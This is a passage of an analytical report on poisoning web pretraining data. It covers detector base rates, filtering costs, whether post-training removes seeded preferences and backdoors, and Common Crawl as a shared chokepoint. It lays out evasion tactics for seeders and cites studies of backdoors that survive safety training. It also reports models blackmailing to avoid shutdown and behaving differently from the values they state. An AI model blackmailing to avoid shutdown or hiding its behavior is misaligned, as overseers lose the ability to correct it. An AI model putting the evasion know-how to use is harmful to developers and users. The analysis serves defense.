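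Each extra host needs its own accounts with enough ordinary activity to look real. A new account costs a few cents, but keeping it from being banned takes work. Reddit screens new accounts, uses language models to look for coordinated activity and asks suspected bots to verify themselves. Global Dating Insights reports that Reddit has also been removing nearly two million fake votes a day. Identical posts are the easiest pattern to spot, so the seeder has another reason to reword each one.

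The host and the developer see different parts of such a campaign. Reddit knows when its accounts signed up and how they vote, but can see little of what the same people do on Medium. A developer with a large crawl can compare the text on both sites, but usually has no information about the accounts.

### Working with hosts

Google asks sites to mark paid links with a "sponsored" tag in the page's code. A developer could use those tags to find paid articles cheaply if it reads them before text extraction discards the code. But giving tagged articles less weight in training would penalize publishers who disclose payments and miss those who don't.

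A developer could limit how much text it takes from any one forum account, which would force a seeder to run more accounts. It could also give more weight to authors with long records. The Zhemao editor would have scored well for years, but after the discovery, author records would have let a developer remove all of that editor's articles at once. All of this requires the developer to keep usernames, which ordinary crawls often lose during text extraction.

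A developer that waits before training must also check whether each post is still up, because the crawler may have saved posts that moderators later deleted. If a host eventually removes half of a seeder's posts, this check doubles the number the seeder must publish, and if it removes nine in ten, the number rises tenfold. The check takes an extra request per page and discards some harmless text that its authors deleted, which many of those authors would probably prefer. A host that licenses its data could reduce these requests by sending a list of deletions.

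Reddit reported in its annual results that it had 121.4 million daily users and $2.2 billion in revenue in 2025. It could lose both if people stopped believing that its posts were genuine, so it pays for spam removal whether or not AI developers ask it to. Developers could help by reporting campaigns they find across several sites, in return for information about the accounts behind them.

But a host enforces its own rules, which may not match what a developer needs. Reddit has left its data-poisoning community alone because it considers the posts satire. Wires and news sites with paid sections have even less reason to help, since the seeder is their customer.

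## Can rare seeded documents be found among trillions of tokens?

Hosts remove some seeded text before a crawler arrives, and developers have to find the rest themselves. Seeded documents are so rare that even an excellent detector will mostly flag documents that were not seeded. How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged text.

### The base rate

The base rate is the share of screened documents that are seeded. Suppose a corpus of 10 billion documents, about the number Olmo 3 had left after deduplication, contains 250 seeded ones. Suppose also that a detector flags 99% of the seeded documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It will flag about 248 seeded documents and 10 million clean ones, so only about one in 40,000 flagged documents is seeded.

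Bayes' rule gives this share, which is the detector's precision:

**precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)**

Here *b* is the base rate (one in 40 million), *r* is recall (the share of seeded documents that the detector flags), and *f* is the false-positive rate (the share of clean documents that it flags). Because the base rate is so small, precision depends almost entirely on *f*. Perfect recall would find two or three more seeded documents, while halving the false-positive rate would double the precision. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 40 million for half the flagged documents to be seeded.

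Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The paper's example is a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from two break-ins. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the other records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected staff to ignore such a system, because studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills found that they lost faith in alarms that were wrong half the time. Break-in records in this example are 800 times as common as seeded documents in the corpus above.

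### When false alarms matter

Security staff have to investigate an alarm, but a developer can delete a flagged document without investigating it. Deleting 10 million documents would shrink the corpus by 0.1%. By comparison, the Olmo team discarded about two-thirds of its deduplicated documents when it chose its final mix.

Deleting much more data can still do little measurable harm to a model's abilities. Tice and colleagues wanted a corpus with almost no discussion of AI, to see how such text affects a model's character. They labeled 529 documents by hand, 230 of which showed AI systems or other nonhuman minds in conflict with people. They wrote a keyword list intended to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the team replaced the flagged documents with repeats of ones that had passed. After post-training, the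 model trained on filtered data averaged 0.48 across seven tests of ability, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered one. The largest drop, from 0.33 to 0.28, was on a test of how well models handle the letters within words.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Deep Ignorance* when they removed text related to dangerous biology. Their keyword list cut 8.4% of pretraining documents, and average accuracy on general tests fell from 56.1% to 55.5%. Both teams trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on a small fraction of the text available on the web. A developer that already uses most of the good text it can find would have less text to replace what it deletes.

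Low precision is a serious problem in three situations. If people have to read the flagged documents, they will read about 40,000 clean ones for each seeded one. If the developer accuses authors or blocklists their sites, it will wrong thousands of innocent people for each seeder it catches. If false alarms fall mostly on a few subjects, languages or small sites, filtering could remove much of the data in those areas. For example, if all 10 million false alarms were in Slovak, removing them would delete 38% of the 26.5 million documents in a leading Slovak web corpus.

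Real filters make more mistakes on some subjects than on others. Tice and colleagues' list mainly caught writing on science, software, biology, and military and government subjects, and they say the method is probably unsuitable for commercial models. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), FineWeb-Edu's classifier strongly favors education and history and reduces the share of text on business, entertainment and travel. Such losses could easily go unnoticed in general test scores.

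### How much a filter must catch

A filter doesn't have to find every seeded document. It only has to keep the number that get through below the number that would change the model. If *n* seeded documents would otherwise enter the corpus and it takes *T* to shift the model, then:

**recall needed: more than 1 − T ÷ n**

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were too few to plant a simple backdoor and 250 were enough, so 100 is a cautious value for *T*. The last column uses the kettle example's invented figures of $1 per published document and a 5% chance of inclusion.

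| Seeded documents that reach the filter | Recall needed if T is 100 | What the seeder pays |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | $5,000 |
| 1,000 | 90% | $20,000 |
| 10,000 | 99% | $200,000 |

A moderately good filter is therefore enough against a small campaign, but a seeder can overwhelm it by publishing more. To get the same number of documents through as it would with no filter, the seeder must publish 2.5 times as many if the filter catches 60% of them, and 100 times as many if it catches 99%.

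These figures are averages, so a careful developer would want a margin. At exactly 60% recall, about half of the 250-document campaigns would get at least 100 documents past the filter. The developer would need recall of about 65% to reduce that chance to one in 20, assuming that the filter catches or misses each document independently. That assumption is optimistic, because a filter that catches 99% of the seeded text in its tests could miss an entire campaign written in an unfamiliar style.

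For most aims, nobody knows *T*. For beliefs, there may be no sharp threshold, because models in several experiments shifted further as the dose grew. A filter with 90% recall would leave the kettle manufacturer with 65 of its 650 articles, and nobody has measured how much those 65 would shift a model.

### What detectors have caught

The detector in the example, with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, is better than any those researchers have tested on text. Ordinary curation barely separates poisoned documents from clean ones. Zhang and colleagues ran three published sets of poisoned documents, together with clean versions of the same documents, through public filters and curation pipelines. Survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned version survived more often. DCLM's quality classifier even scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's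 faulty text above its cutoff, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl.

Purpose-built detectors do somewhat better, but most recent tests use the document collections that chatbots search or the smaller datasets for post-training. *RAGuard* (2026) trained a classifier to tell poisoned documents from genuine ones by their text alone. On one collection, it caught only 23% of the poisoned documents, with precision of about 85%. On another, it caught just under half, with precision of about 65%. The paper suggests that many poisoned documents in the first collection were subtle rewrites, too similar to the originals to tell apart.

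The 85% precision would not carry over to a web corpus. The test appears to have used equal numbers of poisoned and clean documents, in which case the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean ones. At that rate, in a corpus of 10 billion documents, it would flag about 400 million clean documents while catching 57 of the 250 seeded ones, or one seeded document for every seven million flagged. Any precision figure should therefore be reported with the share of test documents that were poisoned.

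Another approach is to look for unusual text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors on post-training data that contained about 2% poisoned examples, and set each detector to flag that share. Most versions caught none of the poisoned examples, and the best caught about 40%. The poisoned examples were ordinary, relevant questions and answers, so nothing about them looked unusual. A well-written kettle review would be hard to detect for the same reason.

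Combining several signals helps but does not eliminate false positives. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for images and their captions, uses six features of each example. It removed examples from datasets that contained no poison, including some that ranked as suspicious on several features.

A detector can also examine the trained model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an AI agent that checks jobs in which a customer gives a commercial model extra training. The agent can read the customer's data and question the model before and after training. It caught 56.2% of harmful jobs at a 1% false-positive rate. Harmful jobs are probably a much larger share of all jobs than seeded documents are of the web, but if one job in 1,000 were harmful, only about 5% of the jobs the agent flagged would be harmful. Comparing the model before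 and after training is also harder in pretraining, where the developer has no version without the suspect text unless it trains one.

### Why groups are easier to find

Large groups of related documents are much easier to find than a few scattered ones. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, gave an AI agent access to 26.5 million Slovak documents from FineWeb2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb. The agent could count and sort the documents freely but read no more than 300. In each of three runs, costing $2.21 to $2.84, it found a farm of 1.4 million machine-generated pages that had passed FineWeb2's filters and made up 5.3% of the collection.

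The farm was spam, with no known connection to seeding, but it shows how much easier it is to find a large group of documents. A random sample of 300 documents would contain about 16 of the farm's pages, but would have only about a 0.3% chance of including any of 250 seeded documents. The same AI model, without the agent's tools, also found the farm when the researchers showed it a random sample. The best of their simple sampling methods found more confirmed problems than any of the agent's runs, at less than half the cost.

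Related pages also share features that can't be seen from any one page. For example, the farm's 2,851 web addresses all belonged to one free hosting service, Google's Firebase. Judging sites instead of pages reduces the work too, since the Slovak collection averages 75 documents per site.

Grouping articles by site can make a weak detector useful. Suppose a detector catches half of all seeded articles and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On a site with 100 articles, it would flag about 50 if the site were seeded and about one if it were clean. The kettle manufacturer's ten sites, with 1,300 articles each, would stand out clearly. But this works only if false alarms are spread randomly across sites. Some of the filters that Zhang and colleagues tested rejected almost all genuine technical documentation, so an entire clean site could look seeded.

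Misjudging a group of sites can also mean deleting many usable documents. The Slovak agent flagged a set of apparently machine-translated sites, and a native speaker then labeled a sample from it without knowing each document's source. Only 7% of the sample was defective, about the same as in a random sample. Deleting the group would have removed about 74,000 documents, most of them usable. By contrast, 74% of the labeled sample from the 1.4-million-page farm was defective.

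A seeder who needs only 250 documents can avoid forming a visible group by placing each on a different site, though this costs more if the developer also checks each site's reputation. The documents must still share a trigger or a message. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that looks for words that recur across retrieved documents and strongly influence a chatbot's answer. It is less sensitive when few documents are poisoned, and it can't distinguish a coordinated campaign from honest agreement, such as many independent reviewers praising the same kettle because it is good.

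Tips can expose a group without anyone analyzing its text, as Reddit users' disclosures did for Zhang and colleagues. One of the tarpits reused its pages, so deduplication would reduce 179 archived copies to 55. But Poison Fountain generated a new response to every request, and the researchers could identify its documents only because they knew the address.

### What screening costs

FineWeb-Edu's classifier took 6,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 AI chips to score 15 trillion tokens, or 400 hours per trillion. At the $1.75 an hour that Tice and colleagues assume, scoring a trillion tokens costs $700. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) reports that fastText, a simpler classifier that looks at words and short phrases, can process 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on 80 ordinary processors.

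The table shows several methods applied to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens in 10 billion documents, and to the 10 million documents flagged in the example. The price of $0.05 per processor-hour and the human reviewer's speed and pay are assumptions. The two figures for a large language model come from Šuppa and colleagues, whose model read only the first 400 characters of each document. The higher figure includes the overhead of the software they used to run the model.

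| Method | Whole corpus | Flagged documents |
|---|---|---|
| fastText, $0.05 per processor-hour | $4,000 | $4 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | $10,500 | $11 |
| Large model, token prices only | $4.7 million | $4,700 |
| Large model, with software overhead | $34 million | $34,000 |
| Human, one minute each at $20 an hour | $3.3 billion | $3.3 million |

The classifiers use little enough compute to run on every document, but they can be wrong. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 82% on a measure that combines precision and recall, judged against a large model's ratings. It also measures educational value rather than seeding.

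Real projects can cost more than such estimates suggest. O'Brien and colleagues calculate that building and running their filters took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. But the filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half. If all of them were reserved throughout, that is about 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the 15,632 GPU-hours that training took. Screening costs depend on the amount of text, while training costs also rise with the size of the model, so screening's share should shrink for larger models. Developers could also share the cost of screening a common archive once.

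Leaving poisoned documents in the pretraining data may be much worse than having to search for them. Graf and colleagues point out that removing the documents' effects may require training a new model from scratch.

A large model's review is not always reliable, and giving it many documents at once to save money can make it less reliable. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model found planted errors reasonably well in batches of one to ten documents, but detection collapsed with 48. The model had to fetch the documents from the web, so failed downloads may explain part of the collapse. In one trial, it reported six errors in a single document, none of them planted, and the researchers did not establish whether they were real.

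Staged screening runs the test that needs the least compute on every document and sends only suspicious documents to a more demanding one. O'Brien and colleagues started with a list of 6,178 biological terms. They cleared the 91.6% of pretraining documents that contained fewer than two of the terms, and a classifier judged the rest. In tests, the list caught 98% of the text the team wanted to remove, but only 44–58% of what it flagged was a correct match. Adding the classifier kept much of the harmless text that the list alone would have removed. Average accuracy on general tests was 57.4% with both stages and 55.5% with the list alone. Accuracy on questions about dangerous biology was about the same with both stages (30.5%) as with the list alone (29.9%), compared with 39.7% without any filtering.

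That list worked because the team knew which subject it wanted to remove. A developer looking for unknown seeders doesn't know which triggers, products or causes to search for. A list of words common in paid kettle reviews would also match honest kettle reviews.

Suppose a large model reviews the 10 million documents that the example's detector flagged, and it flags 90% of the seeded ones and 1% of the clean ones. People would then have about 100,000 documents to read. The detector, the model and the human review would together cost about $78,000, compared with $3.3 million if people read everything the detector flagged.

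But each review also lets some seeded documents back in. Even if the human readers made no mistakes, recall would fall from 99% to 89%. That recall would still be enough to stop a campaign of 250 documents, since only about 27 would get through. With 10,000 documents, about 1,090 would get through instead of 100. A developer that only wants a clean model may therefore be better off deleting everything the first stage flags, and paying for review only when it plans to block a site or the flagged text is hard to replace.

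## Can later training cheaply undo what was seeded?

Some seeded text will get past any filter, but developers then post-train the model on examples they choose. They pay for this post-training whether or not anyone has seeded the corpus. If it erased whatever seeders had put into the base model, seeding would be futile and filtering for it would waste money. Experiments provide fairly good evidence that post-training erases seeded brand preferences in small models. They contradict this for backdoors, and the results for an AI's character are mixed.

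### Brand preferences mostly fade

Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favored one company over another, then instruction-tuned them, which means training them further on example conversations with good answers. None of the examples contained seeded text. At the highest dose, 0.1% of tokens, the seeded text shifted the preferences of the largest base model (1.3 billion parameters) by 19.0 percentage points compared with a clean model of the same size. Instruction tuning reduced that shift to 2.6 points, or 14% of its original size. The 709-million-parameter model kept only 0.9 of 20.7 points, while the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift.

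A bigger dose would not have rescued the kettle manufacturer. The table applies the largest model's results to the kettle example, using the same invented prices as before.

| Seeded share | Cost of the campaign | Shift in base model | Shift after tuning | Cost per remaining point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $18,000 | 11.2 points | 2.3 points | $7,800 |
| 0.01% | $135,000 | 18.7 points | 3.3 points | $41,000 |
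| 0.1% | $1.3 million | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | $500,000 |

The test used 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so the differences between 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points may be due to chance. But a hundredfold increase in the dose, at about 70 times the cost, clearly didn't produce a proportionate increase in influence.

The seeded text in these runs looked like a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Graf and colleagues also tested the same claims without conversational labels. At the 0.1% dose, the unlabeled text moved the largest base model almost as far, by 18.2 points. After tuning, however, that model favored the seeded company slightly less often than the clean model did, and in the 709-million-parameter model only 0.1 points remained. A manufacturer that seeds articles in ordinary prose may therefore lose most or all of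 the effect after tuning. In the two smallest models, though, the unlabeled text survived best, so the effect of wording may depend on model size.

An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025), found that seeded preferences can survive a fuller course of post-training. The team trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them seeded. Some of the seeded text favored one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson, and some made false claims, such as that California is larger than Texas. Post-training included example conversations, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. The finished models still leaned consistently toward the seeded answers. The team did not run the same measurement on its base models, so the results don't show how much of the effect post-training removed.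 The two studies may therefore agree that post-training shrinks a seeded preference without always eliminating it.

### An AI's character can persist, or reverse

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations, then 270,000 preference pairs. Some models had trained on invented documents in which an AI behaves well, and others on documents in which it behaves badly. The invented text made up about 1% of the tokens in the stages where the team added it, except in the last-minute versions, where it was half of a final billion tokens. The table gives the share of test questions on which each model chose the bad action. The finished models had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

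| Text about AI in the training data | Base model | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad behavior added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad behavior added in midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Bad behavior added at the very end | 74% | 43% |
| Good behavior added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good behavior added in midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
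| Good behavior added at the very end | 1% | 9% |

The good-behavior rows are the best evidence that seeding can still have an effect after post-training. A quarter of all answers still differed from the untreated model's after both models went through the same several billion tokens of post-training.

In the third row, the model trained from the start on stories of bad AI ended up behaving better than the model trained on ordinary web text, contrary to the expectation that models become what they read about. The same was true on questions that no invented document had covered, where it made bad choices 15% of the time, against 31% for the untreated model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. That would not fully explain the result, because this model had already begun to improve at the start of midtraining, while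 the share of bad-behavior text stayed the same. The team trained each version only once, so the result could also be partly luck.

The direction of the effect seems to depend on timing. Text about bad AI behavior did lasting harm when added late in training, even though the late versions used a tenth as much. Someone seeding the web can't choose the stage at which a model trains on a page, and few web documents pass the stricter selection for midtraining.

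Adding the text late in training also worked for good behavior. Adding it only in midtraining gave about 80% of the benefit of adding it throughout when the model was instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, and about half without that instruction. Adding the same amount at the very end gave more than 90% of the benefit in both cases.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) then tested the method on a larger model with more demanding post-training. Researchers took a base model about the size of the company's o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good-behavior documents and another on the same number of tokens from their bad-behavior documents. They then gave both copies and an untreated one the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

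On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models still differed in the expected order, though by less than before. The differences mostly vanished in more realistic tests. In five of seven tests of chat behavior, the model trained on bad behavior scored about the same as the one trained on good behavior, and in a sixth it scored better. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. Post-training unrelated to the seeded subject apparently hid most of the effect, at least outside questions that resembled the documents.

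Both treated models also matched or beat the untreated one in every chat test. OpenAI's researchers suspect that the documents helped by making the subject of AI behavior more familiar, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. If so, writing about kind AI and writing about treacherous AI could have the same small effect.

### Hidden triggers survive

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), the best-known evidence that post-training can fail, found that safety training on clean data may leave a backdoor in place. Its main limitation, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is that Hubinger's team planted the backdoor after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data, whereas a seeder on the web has to reach the model through pretraining.

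Zhang and colleagues removed that limitation by seeding the pretraining corpus itself. Besides the belief shifts, they tested three backdoors, two of which survived post-training. One of these made the model write gibberish, and it survived even when the seeded text made up only 0.001% of tokens. The third backdoor, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, failed, but the models had never reliably learned that behavior, so the failure isn't evidence that post-training removed it.

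Hu and colleagues used a longer course of clean post-training that ended with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The triggered behavior survived this training and was stronger in larger models. It became common only after the first stage taught the models to act as assistants, and the later stages barely reduced it. Without the trigger, the seeded models almost never showed the behavior and performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have had no reason to look for a problem.

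### Why the experiments disagree

Whether a seeded behavior depends on a trigger explains much of the pattern. Post-training changes a model by correcting what it does on the training examples. If no example contains the trigger, the model never shows the unwanted behavior during post-training, so there is nothing to correct. A brand preference can affect any answer that compares the two brands, so post-training can expose and correct it without a trigger.

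Coverage probably matters for character too. Tice and colleagues' post-training included 150,000 conversations about safety, but these mostly dealt with toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test questions were about deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had trained on good behavior throughout made bad choices 9% of the time before post-training and 13% after.

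Anthropic has a similar explanation for why its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in a test to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the relevant safety training was ordinary chat, while the test had the model acting as an agent with tools. They think the model filled this gap with expectations from pretraining, including science fiction about rogue AI. In one test, the model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training had applied mainly to a character called Claude. If they are right, seeded text about AI has the most influence in situations that the developer's examples didn't cover.

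Coverage does not obviously explain the results of Graf and colleagues. Their instruction tuning used general chat and safety examples, which presumably contained little about Boeing and Airbus, yet the model's preference for one over the other almost disappeared. Perhaps the examples trained the model to answer comparisons evenly in general. This might also explain why model size had opposite effects in different studies. If larger models learn more from every kind of example, they would learn the even-handed habit better and also better retain a trigger that never appears in the later examples. No experiment has tested this, and Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of size for most of their seeded behaviors.

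The results also depend on how researchers measure success. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in 32 tries, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. By that method, an 8% chance on each try would give a success rate of 93%. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two sentences, so their 2.6 points measure a slight preference in a single answer. The average answer matters more to a company that wants customers to hear its name. Post-training can therefore ruin an investment in brand seeding while giving little protection against sabotage.

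A larger dose helps some seeded behaviors survive but not others. The gibberish backdoor was clearly effective at a dose of 0.001% and about as strong at 0.01% as at 0.1%. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, the belief shift that survived tuning was about the same at all three doses.

### Developers can seed their own models

If a small amount of text added late in training can shape an assistant's character, the developer is in the best position to write it. The late versions in Tice and colleagues' experiment used about 500 million tokens of invented text, or about 680,000 documents, which would cost about $300 to write at the small-model price used earlier. To get the same number of documents into a corpus at a 5% inclusion rate, an outsider would have to publish 13.6 million, which would cost $13.6 million at $1 each. The outsider also could not make the model train on them last.

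Kutasov and colleagues had AI models write documents about the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, along with stories about admirable AI characters. They trained a base model on this text before post-training. With a large and well-made collection, the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories were about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

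Two differences may explain why this worked when OpenAI's attempt did not. OpenAI used Tice and colleagues' documents unchanged and left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. Anthropic wrote text about the specific character it wanted and followed it with training toward the same character. Anthropic has also described a related method called model spec midtraining, based on the idea that examples of good behavior often fit several possible motives. The model is first trained on documents that explain the intended principles, which are supposed to determine which motive it learns from the examples.

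Fiction alone is less dependable. Tice and colleagues also tried adding about 880 million tokens of public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion. These improved the base model much less than the documents about high-stakes choices did, perhaps because most of each novel was about something else. Kutasov and colleagues got a significant improvement from only 14 million tokens of stories, but they wrote those stories to show an AI acting on the constitution. Volunteers who publish uplifting AI fiction probably have less effect per word than either company could.

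Besides costing money to write, the developer's own text can make the model less capable. In Tice and colleagues' finished models, average scores on seven tests of ability fell from 0.49 to 0.45 when the team added good-behavior text throughout training, and to 0.47 when it added the text late. Reinforcement learning may be an alternative. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behavior on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered.

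### Correcting a known belief

Developers do general post-training without knowing what seeders wrote. If they find out, they can train against it directly, and the best evidence suggests that this takes very little text.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns trading runs to ships' crews. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing work fairly. They then trained it on 8,192 sample decisions in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter and the cheapest choice later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

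The researchers then repeated the process, changing only 164 of the sample decisions, or 2%, so that the dispatcher chose the cheaper crew over the one the charter required. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. The 164 examples contained 45,000 or 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both counts), less than a two-thousandth of the text they overrode. The effect was smaller in the reverse experiment. A model trained to maximize profit did so 92% of the time at first, and 46% of the time after 2% of its examples favored the charter.

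This is discouraging for a seeder, who could fill the web with text about how an AI should make a certain kind of decision, only for a developer to reverse the effect with a few hundred examples. But a developer's own midtraining is just as fragile. A few careless post-training examples that contradict it might undo expensive work on a model's character.

The correction was also incomplete. It changed what the model did, but when asked about its values, the model endorsed the charter about as often as before. An auditor who only talked to it would have missed the change in behavior. In the wrong-capitals experiment described earlier, models similarly passed a factual check but made altered decisions. A developer therefore has to test both what a model says and what it does before declaring a belief corrected.

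Baines and colleagues corrected the model on the same task they tested, in a fictional setting, and ran most versions only once. Corrections may not work as well in related situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 scenarios resembling their blackmail test, all showing the right choice, and misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios of this kind and had a blackmail rate near zero. But in very different situations it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Similarly, if a model is trained to stop favoring a kettle using only questions about durability, it could still recommend that kettle in a list of wedding presents.

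Quicker fixes seem to do little to dislodge planted beliefs. *Believe It or Not* tested how firmly a 70-billion-parameter model held such beliefs, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model used the false temperature when it wrote software for an oven. Telling it that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense lowered belief only slightly. The model also usually held its position when another AI argued against it for four turns. In a second model, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Only the claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were fragile.

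A generic warning to distrust the training data is therefore unlikely to remove a plausible seeded claim. The researchers also tried editing a model's parameters directly to change one fact at a time. This often changed one consequence of the fact but not others, so it would probably be a poor way to correct seeded claims. These experiments don't show whether a false belief from pretraining survives post-training, because the researchers added the beliefs to a model that had already been through post-training.

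Further training may also undo a correction. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues, which found that further training quickly erases behavior learned in fine-tuning, while behavior learned in pretraining is far more robust. If the same is true of seeded beliefs, a customer who fine-tunes a corrected model for an unrelated purpose could bring back the kettle manufacturer's claim. The developer would need to repeat its tests after every round of training.

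### What each remedy costs

Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for each full training run, which comes to about $35,000 at $1.75 an hour. The table estimates the computing cost of other remedies for the same model, assuming that every token costs the same to train on. The figure for a correction assumes 10 million tokens of examples, the most that Baines and colleagues used at that stage.

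| Remedy | Tokens | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted correction | 10 million | $0.64 |
| Extra text at the very end of base training | 1 billion | $64 |
| General post-training, example conversations only | 4 billion | $250 |
| Repeating midtraining | 50 billion | $3,200 |
| Retraining from scratch | 550 billion | $35,000 |

Retraining a model with 100 billion parameters on a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would cost about $14 million by the same method, and the correction would cost about $9. Leading developers' post-training probably costs far more than these figures suggest, since it includes long stretches of reinforcement learning. But they need it anyway to make a useful assistant, so any protection it gives against seeding adds no cost.

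Computing accounts for very little of a correction's cost. Writing 164 examples with a leading model would cost about $2. The developer also has to find the seeded claim, establish the truth, and check that the correction works without side effects. If that took $1,000 of staff time, correcting the kettle claim would still cost far less than the manufacturer's $18,000 campaign. At that price, a developer could correct 14,000 separate beliefs before retraining the larger model became cheaper.

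The price is low only if the developer knows what to correct. A developer could try to cover every subject that someone might seed, but at 80,000 tokens each, a million subjects would require 80 billion tokens of examples, about 20 times as many as Tice and colleagues used in two passes over their entire set of example conversations. The developer would also need the right answer for each subject, and there may be no reliable test of, for example, which kettle lasts longest. Backdoors are even harder to correct, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write examples that contain it.

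Looking inside the model is only of limited help in finding planted falsehoods. *Believe It or Not* trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to separate them from true statements. The classifiers caught most of the planted facts but missed the most plausible ones, which are the kind a careful seeder would choose. The classifiers also needed a statement to test, so a developer would already have to suspect the claim.

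A developer that retrains its model must first identify the seeded documents, or the new model will train on them again. Even if the developer can identify them, it must weigh the $14 million cost of retraining against a correction that costs about $1,000 but may miss some of the decisions the seeded text has changed.

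## Should developers pool their defenses at Common Crawl?

Many developers train on copies of the same pages because most large open corpora start from Common Crawl. They could search that archive for seeded text once and share the results, so that each developer doesn't have to repeat the search.

### How the archive works

Gil Elbaz, who had worked at Google, founded Common Crawl in 2007 to give researchers and small companies the kind of web data that only large search engines had. The nonprofit has about 18 staff and gets most of its money from Elbaz's family foundation. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, and anyone can download it for free. Common Crawl reported that its November 2026 crawl contained 2.2 billion pages, or about 420 terabytes of uncompressed content.

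Each crawl is a sample of the web. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, describes how the software chooses pages. It draws on a database of addresses, which held about 25 billion in August 2023, and ranks domains by harmonic centrality:

**harmonic centrality = the sum of 1 ÷ d over all other sites**

Here *d* is the number of links it takes to get from the other site to the domain. The crawler fetches more pages from domains with higher scores. It also favors pages it hasn't fetched recently, though about half the addresses in each crawl come from earlier crawls.

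Common Crawl's *cc-webgraph-statistics* explains that this measure is harder to manipulate than PageRank, which spammers can inflate with networks of sites that link to one another. But a seeder can still buy a better score. If the kettle manufacturer's new site has links only from ten obscure sites that nobody links to, its score is 10. If it instead had a single link from a site that 1,000 others link to, it would score 1 for that site and ½ for each of the others, or 501 in total. An expensive link could therefore get more of the manufacturer's articles archived, even if no developer checks links.

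Google's C4, Hugging Face's FineWeb and many other open corpora are filtered copies of Common Crawl's archive. Graf and colleagues point out that every document in DCLM and FineWeb comes from it. Baack looked at 47 text models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on a filtered version of the archive. Most of their developers used a version that somebody else had filtered.

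Outsiders can't tell how much of a current frontier model's training text comes from Common Crawl, and Baack's count is too old to show it. More than 80% of the tokens in OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, came from filtered Common Crawl data, but OpenAI disclosed nothing about the training data for GPT-4. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers.

### One search, many beneficiaries

A common source makes seeding cheaper per model. If ten developers use the archive and each one's filters let through 5% of the kettle articles, the manufacturer's $18,000 campaign reaches ten models at $1,800 each. The articles can also keep reaching new models for years, because developers combine new crawls with old ones.

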